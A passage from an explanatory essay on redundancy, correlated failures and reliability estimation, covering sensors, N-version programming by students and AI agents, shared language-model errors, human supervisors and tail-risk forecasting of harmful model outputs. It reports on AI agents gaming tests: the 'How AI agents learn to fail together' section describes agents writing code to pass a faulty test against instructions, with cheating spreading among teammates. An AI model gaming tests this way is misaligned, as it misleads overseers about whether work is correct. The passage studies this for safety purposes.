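Even when no threshold will stop the warehouse vehicle at a glass partition, a camera mounted beside its scanner might detect the partition's metal frame. Unlike a buffer, redundancy can therefore protect against an error of any size, as long as the other components don't make the same error.

### The arithmetic of independence

Two components fail independently if a failure of one makes a failure of the other neither more nor less likely. With a failure rate of *p* each, both then fail with probability

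*p* × *p* = *p*²,

which is one in a million for a scanner and a camera that each miss one obstacle in 1,000. In exchange, a vehicle that stops when either sensor detects something stops more often for nothing. If each sensor reports an obstacle in 1% of empty scenes, the pair does so in almost 2%.

With three sensors, the vehicle can follow the majority. The vote misses an obstacle if exactly two sensors miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

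3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

This is about 3 in a million. By the same formula, voting cuts false alarms from 1% to 0.03%, so it reduces both kinds of error. Voting helps only if each component is right more than half the time. Three sensors that each miss 60% of obstacles would miss 65% when they vote.

Some systems compare the outputs of two components and switch to a safe state when they disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Such a system gives a wrong answer only when both programs make the same mistake, but it needs a safe state to switch to.

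### Common-mode failure

In a common-mode failure, several components fail together on the same input or from the same cause. Suppose dust causes 5% of each sensor's misses and always blinds both, while the other 95% are independent. The pair then fails with probability

0.05*p* + (0.95*p*)² = 0.000050 + 0.0000009,

which is about 51 in a million, or 51 times the rate that independence predicts. The table gives failures per million obstacles for several arrangements.

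| Arrangement | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two sensors, either can stop the vehicle | 1 | 51 |
| Three sensors, majority vote | 3 | 53 |
| Three sensors, any can stop the vehicle | 0.001 | 50 |

The pair is still about 20 times as safe as one sensor. However, adding a third sensor that dust also blinds would help very little, and halving each sensor's failure rate only halves the pair's rate instead of quartering it. The designer would gain far more by keeping the dust out. Even if common causes accounted for only 0.1% of each sensor's failures, they would double the pair's failure rate.

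A developer can look for shared causes by checking how often the camera misses an obstacle that the scanner has missed. If the two sensors failed independently, this would happen 0.1% of the time. In the dusty warehouse it would happen about 5% of the time, so a hundred scanner misses would probably reveal the problem. Confirming that the rate is as low as 0.1% is much harder, because it would take about 3,000 scanner misses in which the camera never missed the same obstacle. At one scanner miss per 1,000 obstacles, that requires 3 million obstacles. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to accept it as an axiom.

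At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, a single tsunami overwhelmed both a buffer and a set of redundant components. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's external power, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, whose defences were designed for a maximum of 5.7 metres. It came over the sea wall and flooded generators and electrical equipment, much of it in basements. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

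More generators in the basements that flooded at Fukushima Daiichi would not have helped. One generator at reactor 6 kept running because it was on higher ground and cooled by air instead of seawater, and its power helped operators keep the fuel in reactors 5 and 6 from melting. An analysis that multiplied the generators' individual failure rates would have missed the risk of one flood disabling several of them.

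### Why separately built programs fail together

Copies of one program make the same mistakes, so a vote among copies cannot correct them. In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming instead, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the system takes the majority result. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that teams can make related mistakes even if they never meet.

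Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the versions that programmers might write that fail on input *x*. It measures how hard the input is. A version chosen at random fails with probability *p*, the average of θ over all inputs. Two versions chosen separately both fail on input *x* with probability θ(*x*)², so over all inputs

probability that both fail = average of θ² = *p*² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Otherwise the versions fail together more often than *p*² predicts, even without any copying between them. The two failures are independent on any single input, but they are correlated across inputs because one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard, and the other version is more likely to fail on a hard input.

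The next table applies their formulas to four invented cases. In each case, a single version fails on 1,000 inputs per million, but the number and difficulty of the hard inputs vary.

| Hard inputs | Share of versions that fail on them | Two versions both fail, per million | Vote of three fails, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, equally | 0.1% | 1 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 100 | 280 |
| 1 in 500 | 50% | 500 | 1,000 |
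| 1 in 900 | 90% | 900 | 1,080 |

In the last case, voting makes the system slightly worse because the majority is usually wrong on the only inputs that matter. As the number of versions grows, the vote fails on nearly every input where more than half of all possible versions would fail, and on almost none where fewer than half would. Adding versions therefore cannot correct a mistake that most programmers would make.

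*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller) extends the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods, and shows that this makes joint failure less likely. The probability that a version from method A and a version from method B both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the methods' difficulties, θ_A and θ_B. The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than if their failures were independent. This is a reason to combine a laser scanner with a camera. The scanner detects glass poorly and the camera works poorly in the dark, whereas two scanners of different makes would both have trouble with glass.

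### Programs written by students and by AI agents

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system. Each program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, accepted each program once it had passed 200 random tests, and then ran all 27 on a million more.

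Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of them.

The shared faults that the researchers first analysed all appeared in programs by students from both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees.

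The experiment drew strong objections. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some proponents of N-version programming of making inaccurate statements about their work. They had originally concluded that the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version systems might still be useful but less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

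*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Its 69 configurations combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million more. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently.

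They then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and let each group vote. On average, a single program failed 387.44 times in a million and a group failed 130.99 times, so voting cut failures to about a third. If the three programs had failed independently, each at the average rate *p*, a group would have failed only about 0.45 times in a million (3*p*²), so the actual figure was about 290 times as high.

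A simple model reproduces the average for groups of three almost exactly. Suppose 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 tests. A vote then fails on all 419 whenever the group contains at least two of the 18. This happens in 5,406 groups, which gives an average of 131.0 failures per group. In this model, the shared mistake accounts for 157 of an average program's 387 failures, and voting reduces the 157 only to 131. Voting removes nearly all of the remaining 230, most of which come from one very bad program that failed 10,469 times. Voting therefore protected much better against one unusually bad program than against a mistake that many programs shared.

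Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Changing the programming language did not prevent this mistake. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed some tests, and in 81 of those pairs they failed exactly the same ones.

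Ron and colleagues conclude that voting among AI-written programs is a useful engineering strategy. That conclusion seems fair when another version costs little, although they tested only one specification. A developer who relied on the independence formula would still have promised a system hundreds of times more reliable than the real one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) is a broader study, covering 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. Of the programs that passed basic tests, 88% were completely correct on average. Voting among these programs raised the figure to 90% with three versions and 91% with five, which was 43% and 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from one model, the shares were only 27% and 24%. Changing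 the wording of the instructions made little difference.

When failures are costly, a share of the possible gain can sound too reassuring. Voting in the experiment by Ron and colleagues achieved 66% of the possible gain by the same kind of measure, but the groups still failed 290 times as often as they would have if their programs had failed independently. Nogueira and colleagues also found that programs failed together more often on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input. Ordinary tests may therefore overstate how independent the versions are on unusual inputs.

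Programs that fail in different ways can still share a cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, but most relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. The best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97 when they voted, below the 0.98 that the better of the two scored alone. The study left out the largest models of its time, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

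### Shared errors of language models

Developers also combine language models to answer questions or check each other's work. Different companies train these models, but often on much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, rather than the one-third expected by chance. For 349 models on questions that mostly had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

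The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs, where the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies used different tasks and measures, one counting identical wrong answers and the other failures on the same tests, so it is unclear whether better models will work better as backups for one another.

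Shared errors also make a model a less reliable inspector. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. The judges also underrated more accurate models.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model scored 0.905 and the majority vote 0.843. The vote beat the average model, which scored about 0.75, but a vote among 15 models of that accuracy with independent errors would have scored about 0.98. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way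 to identify when a minority was right. Some of the hardest questions concerned a document that the models had not been given, so part of the shared error came from the test itself.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how far an unlimited number of models could reduce the error rate. In their model, each answer depends partly on a difficulty that all the models share and partly on the individual model's luck. If every model is wrong with probability ε and the correlation between the underlying scores of any two is ρ, the error rate can't fall below

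Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, the floor is about 3.5%. Turkmen and colleagues also prove that if errors were independent, the best group would simply consist of the most accurate models. With correlated errors, a weaker model can be more valuable if it makes different mistakes.

Averaging has a similar limit when the answer is a number. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small and medium-sized models to estimate quantities that people can only guess at. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been independent and centred on zero, the reduction would have been 74–79%. A model's repeated answers to the same question varied little, but their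 average was often far from the truth. Likewise, if the warehouse scanner always reads 30 centimetres too long, averaging its readings doesn't remove that error.

Three rounds of discussion between the copies shrank the spread of answers within a team by 93% but hardly changed the shared error. A supervisor who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become more confident in answers that were not much more accurate.

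Developers can try to choose models that differ in ways that make them less likely to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how well a file-compression program could shorten two models' responses when it processed them together, since responses with a similar structure compress well together. The study corrected for response length and character frequency, and used only open-ended prompts unrelated to the later tests.

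They then compared five-model groups chosen for diversity with other groups of similar ability. Under a majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for the others. The improvement is useful but far smaller than independent models would give, and Tieman and Markou attribute the shortfall partly to the limited diversity among the 38 models they could choose from.

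### Checks that share a premise

Two calculations can use different software and still depend on the same mistaken assumption. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes such a failure in a comparison of two public satellite catalogues. A Python program and a set of database queries each calculated seven totals, and the system would report success only if all seven matched. They did, but three were wrong. For example, both calculations found that the catalogues disagreed about whether 932 objects were still in orbit, when the correct number was about 220.

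Both calculations had imported a list of status codes from the same file, which led them to treat an object as still in orbit if its record ended with a docking. For example, the Gemini 8 spacecraft docked with another vehicle in 1966 and later landed, so one catalogue's entry ended with the docking and the other's with the landing. The entries were compatible, but both calculations counted a disagreement. Rovai corrected the total to 261 after reading the catalogue's documentation, and only a later check against the objects' full histories showed that 261 was also wrong.

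He then asked three language models to write an independent check of the faulty calculation. Of 75 attempts, 72 reproduced the wrong total. When the prompt included the catalogue's own definitions of the codes, 29 of 30 attempts did. He tested only one system with one family of errors, so these results are little guide to how often checks fail elsewhere. The warehouse vehicle's scanner and camera software could also share a mistake if both used a floor plan that left out the glass partition.

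### How AI agents learn to fail together

Components that start out independent may not stay that way if they can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

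When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Two independent agents with a 7% rate would both cheat about 0.5% of the time. If the second agent always sees the first one's work, and the system accepts the first one's cheat, both would cheat about 6.6% of the time (0.07 × 0.94), so the second agent would add almost no protection.

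An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but other agents could still see the rejected code, and 34% of them cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

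The effect varied greatly. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the fault all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The results are a reason for designers who want agents to check one another to have each agent finish its own work before it can see the others' work.

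### The human supervisor

Many AI systems rely on a person as the last backup, such as the safety driver in a self-driving test car. A person can be a good backup because people and software make different mistakes. For example, someone who has never seen an overturned lorry will still recognise one, while software may not. But people find it difficult to watch for something that almost never happens, so a supervisor is more likely to miss a failure when the software rarely fails.

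In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. Over a two-hour watch, they missed double steps more often after the first half hour. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target object. The participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

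These figures suggest how a better predictor could make its supervisor less reliable. Suppose an update makes the software fail a tenth as often, and the supervisor's miss rate rises from 7% to 30% because there is rarely anything to catch. The number of failures the supervisor misses then drops by a factor of only about 2.3 (10 × 7/30). The miss rates come from a laboratory search task, so the calculation only illustrates the mechanism. False alarms also tire supervisors and could make the result worse.

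In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, which the investigators called a typical effect of complacency about automation. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. These decisions left the car with fewer backups, and the driver was not watching the road when the software failed.

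A supervisor's miss rate can at least be measured. At many airports, software inserts fake weapons into some of the X-ray images that security staff inspect. This exposes staff to threats more often and shows managers how many of the fakes staff miss. A warehouse operator could similarly mix recorded near misses into the live scenes that remote supervisors watch. The measured rate would apply only to dangers like the recorded ones, and supervisors might respond differently if they learned to recognise the tests.

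## Estimating the tail from which a margin is set

An airport needs only a few hundred fake weapons to measure how many its staff miss, because such misses are fairly common. The failures that determine the size of a safety margin are much rarer. In the warehouse, the cheapest buffer was 1.38 metres if the scanner's errors had an exponential tail and 12.6 metres if they had a Pareto tail. A month of ordinary driving might not show which tail they had.

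### What a clean record shows

Suppose the vehicle makes *n* independent approaches to an obstacle without a collision. If each approach ends in a collision with probability *p*, a clean record has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, for *n* above 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above 3%.

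To support a rate of one in a million, the vehicle needs 3 million approaches without a collision. At 1,000 approaches a day, that takes more than eight years. If one collision occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million approaches.

The rule can also mislead people who use it to be cautious. Suppose ten components each have a clean record of 3,000 trials, so that each has an upper bound of 0.1%. Adding the bounds gives an upper bound of 1% on the chance that at least one component fails. But if the ten rates added up to 1%, the ten records would almost never all be clean, and the correct 95% bound on their sum is still 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this compounding, and of comparisons that mix methods. For example, a scanner with no failures in 100 trials has an upper bound of 3%, while one with a single failure in 100 has an observed rate of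 1%, so a buyer who compares those two figures will wrongly prefer the second scanner.

### The limits of reliability testing

Some industries require much lower failure rates than one in a million. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. They ask how much testing it would take to believe that a program meets the requirement.

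Their calculation starts from an observer with no opinion about the failure rate λ, who treats all values as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours, e^(−λ*t*), over this density gives

probability of *t* more hours without failure = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would shorten the test to about 114 years.

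An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of a system needs less testing, but most of the observer's confidence then comes from that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. To conclude this, the observer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test began.

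Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In the testing of one command and control system, the estimated time between failures grew 3.7-fold while the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the tester has to start accumulating failure-free hours again after each fix, and likewise each time a developer retrains a neural network.

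A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a development method has met its target *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it will meet the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that chance is about 92%.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that their 1993 paper set no fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Readers often credit the paper with one, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the main doubt was whether the simulator and the program that judges the results could be trusted. For example, a simulated warehouse without glass partitions could run for a billion hours and never produce the scanner's worst error.

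### Adding prior evidence

One reply to the 1993 argument is that inspection and mathematical proof can justify some confidence that a program has no dangerous faults at all. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, write this probability as *P*. If the program is faulty, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability *q*. After *n* demands without failure, the chance of surviving *m* more is

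[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*n*+*m*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*].

Nobody knows *q*, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the lowest chance of surviving the next *m* demands. This value is neither very small nor large, because a very small *q* would rarely cause a failure in future and a large one would probably have caused one already. When *n* and *m* are equal and *P* is 0.5, the worst value is about 0.9/*n*, and the chance of surviving another *n* demands is 83%. With *P* at 0.9, the chance is 97%. Both are much higher than the 50% from testing alone, but the guaranteed chance falls towards *P* as *m* grows.

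In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini use this result to explain how regulators can approve an aircraft type after about 1,000 test flights, even though the type may eventually make 100 million flights or more. The regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, not in the type's whole lifetime. If those months pass without failure, the longer record supports a larger fleet for the next six months. Rushby and colleagues propose experiments to find out whether realistic values of *P* are high enough for this to work.

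The argument suits simple programs better than learned ones. A developer who knows that a neural network misses some obstacles has to set *P* to zero, and the guarantee no longer holds. A related method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a weaker claim, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and assumes the worst about everything else. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), high initial confidence of this kind could reduce the amount of failure-free driving required of a self-driving car to a feasible level.

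The initial confidence then matters a lot. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how far a vehicle's record in one setting supports a safety claim in another. In its example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence and sees 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the final confidence from 84% to about 90%, where it levels off. The prior assumptions help determine that ceiling, so more driving in the old setting cannot make up for low initial confidence.

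Pessimistic assumptions can lead to overconfident conclusions. If an assessor assumes that a faulty program would fail on nearly every demand, they will treat one success as almost proving that the program has no faults. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds a similar problem with driving records that count failures without separating misses from false alarms. Assessors who try to use such records conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises analysts to be "candid" rather than "conservative", by using all the information they have and reporting the full range of uncertainty.

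### Forecasting from near failures

A clean record doesn't show whether any of the successes came close to failure. Engineers can learn how a bridge behaves under its normal load by testing it at twice that load, because stress is continuous. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software usually has no such measure of stress, since failures come from particular combinations of events. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a continuous measure for language models, which choose their answers partly at random. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it, and that chance measures how close the request comes to causing a failure.

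Their method produces a tail forecast, an estimate of failures too rare to appear in testing, extrapolated from the cases that came closest to failing. It works as follows:

1. Collect test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. For each query, estimate the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer.
3. Convert *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
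4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
5. If the model will receive *n* queries in use, extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

The next table applies these steps to a hypothetical model. A tester with 1,000 queries can measure the first two rows and extrapolate the rest from the line.

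| How rare the query is | Score | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −3.14 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −2.11 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.60 | 0.7% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | −1.09 | 5% |

Each tenfold increase in rarity adds about 0.51 to the score, but the probability rises much less evenly. In a test of 1,000 queries, none would have more than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, while a million queries would probably include one that succeeds about 5% of the time.

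Using the straight line means assuming that the scores have an exponential tail, as van Dantzig did for floods. Jones and colleagues justify this assumption with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. The largest values of many distributions approach one of three standard forms, including the Gumbel distribution, which has an exponential tail.

The researchers tested the method with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so they could check each forecast against queries it wasn't based on. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time.

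Over a wider range of test sizes, the straight line fitted to the ten most dangerous queries underestimated the riskiest query 34% of the time. A log-normal fit, which describes all the scores with a single bell curve, was too low 72% of the time. That curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, so this result favours fitting the tail separately.

A developer might respond to these errors by adding a margin. If the riskiest query must have no more than a 1% chance of success, the developer could require a forecast below 0.1%. Of the forecasts made from 900 queries, at most 14% were too low by more than a factor of ten. But the forecast errors appear to have a long tail of their own. Over the wider range, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, yet the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or 50-fold. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong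 by more than 3,000-fold on average, though many of these errors probably concerned tiny probabilities, because the average difference between predicted and true probabilities was below 0.02.

The method can also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment is harmful. That chance can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million risk produce at least one harmful answer 63% of the time.

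Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many queries as they tested, but popular models receive billions. They also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and changes tactics would violate that assumption.

### Importance sampling

The forecast depends on good estimates of *p*, which take a lot of computation when *p* is small. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly, but a model can express the same information in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability of any harmful answer.

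They first showed that checking one answer per request can miss many requests that sometimes produce harmful answers. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe beyond 1,000 answers per request.

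Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is slow, and even if none were harmful, the 3/*n* rule would still allow a risk of up to 3 in 10,000. Importance sampling needs fewer samples. The researchers sample from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the original model gives answer *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the altered model with probability *q*(*x*), each harmful answer counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. The estimated risk is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples.

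Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model once in 10. A sample of 500 answers from the original would probably contain no harmful ones, while 500 from the altered model would contain about 50. If each harmful answer has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000, which is correct. In tests by Angell and colleagues, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

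The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original gives some type of harmful answer once in 10,000 responses but the altered model gives it only once in a million, 500 samples from the altered model will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will leave that risk out. The method also needs access to the model's internal weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and errors in those judgments will affect the estimate.

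Rewording a request slightly often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous of the 25 rewrites. A developer who measured only the original wording would have based the margin on far too low an estimate of the risk.

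They then used 30% of these rewrites to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was easier than predicting the worst risk in a real deployment, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first. Also, if the researchers split the rewrites individually at random, nearly every request would have had versions in both groups.

### When the test set lacks a kind of input

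In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested tail forecasts on real users' prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that each model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts of the worst case were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

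Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error of a forecast into three parts. The first is random noise from the few scores used to fit the line, which usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. The second comes from curvature, because the true scores rise above the line if their tail is heavier than exponential and fall below it if the tail is lighter. The third appears when the test set lacks a rare kind of input, and it always makes the forecast too low.

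Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a special kind that gets a harmful answer half the time. A test of 900 prompts has only a 9% chance of including one, while a deployment of 90,000 will include about nine. In the invented table, the forecast for a 1-in-100,000 query was 0.7%, but the true figure would be at least 50%. A better line cannot correct this, because the ordinary prompts contain no information about the special ones. The vehicle's designer faced the same problem with mirrored walls.

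This may explain why forecasts in the earlier study were more often too high than too low. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from one set of instructions, so the queries were probably alike, while real users write many kinds of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment, so a developer cannot rely on a general check that the test data resemble real use.

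### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose a third option besides a wider margin and a better predictor. They train the model itself so that its ordinary near failures indicate how bad its worst failures will be. At each step they randomly split a large collection of inputs into a small "fit set", which represents the test, and a large "deployment set". They forecast the worst scores in the large set from the small one, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

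A model could satisfy this training objective by becoming more dangerous, because a forecast that is too low becomes accurate if ordinary inputs get riskier. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error on new data fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore adjusts the model only when doing so would lower a score.

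They tested this in two artificial settings, each with a rare kind of input that the fit set usually lacked. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it, and training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. In the other, a program had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. Training cut the squared error there by a factor of 14. These factors overstate the practical improvement because the errors are squared. A 60-fold cut in squared error reduces the error itself, measured on a log scale, by a factor of 7.7, so a forecast that was wrong by 100-fold would be wrong by about 1.8-fold.

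The comparison with ordinary training was mixed. On the grids, training the program to score well cut the squared error by a factor of 15, and forecast training had no advantage until the researchers also applied a standard correction to the forecasts. With the correction, forecast training cut the error by a factor of 52 and ordinary training by a factor of 26. In the password game, training the model directly to keep the secret cut the squared error less than sixfold, but both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. When the worst risk is that small, a 100-fold error in the forecast makes no practical difference.

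A gentler version of the method changes the model as little as possible, which makes it a better test of forecasting alone. On the toxic prompts from real users, it cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of prompts. An improvement of that size would turn a forecast 63 times too low into one about 10 times too low, so the developer would still need a margin, but a much smaller one.

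In the warehouse, a designer could use recordings from many sites to train the vehicle's software until the largest errors in an ordinary week predicted the largest errors in ten years. The designer could then use that prediction to set the buffer. Some of the recordings would have to include glass partitions, because the training requires examples of the rare inputs that the later tests will lack. This training would not protect against a kind of input that nobody has recorded.

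Training against a score can also make the score less trustworthy, as Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge. The password score was based only on the first word of a reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies each from the original and trained versions of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. They didn't train any model with more than 8 billion parameters, so the method is untested on the largest systems.

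### Limiting exposure instead of forecasting

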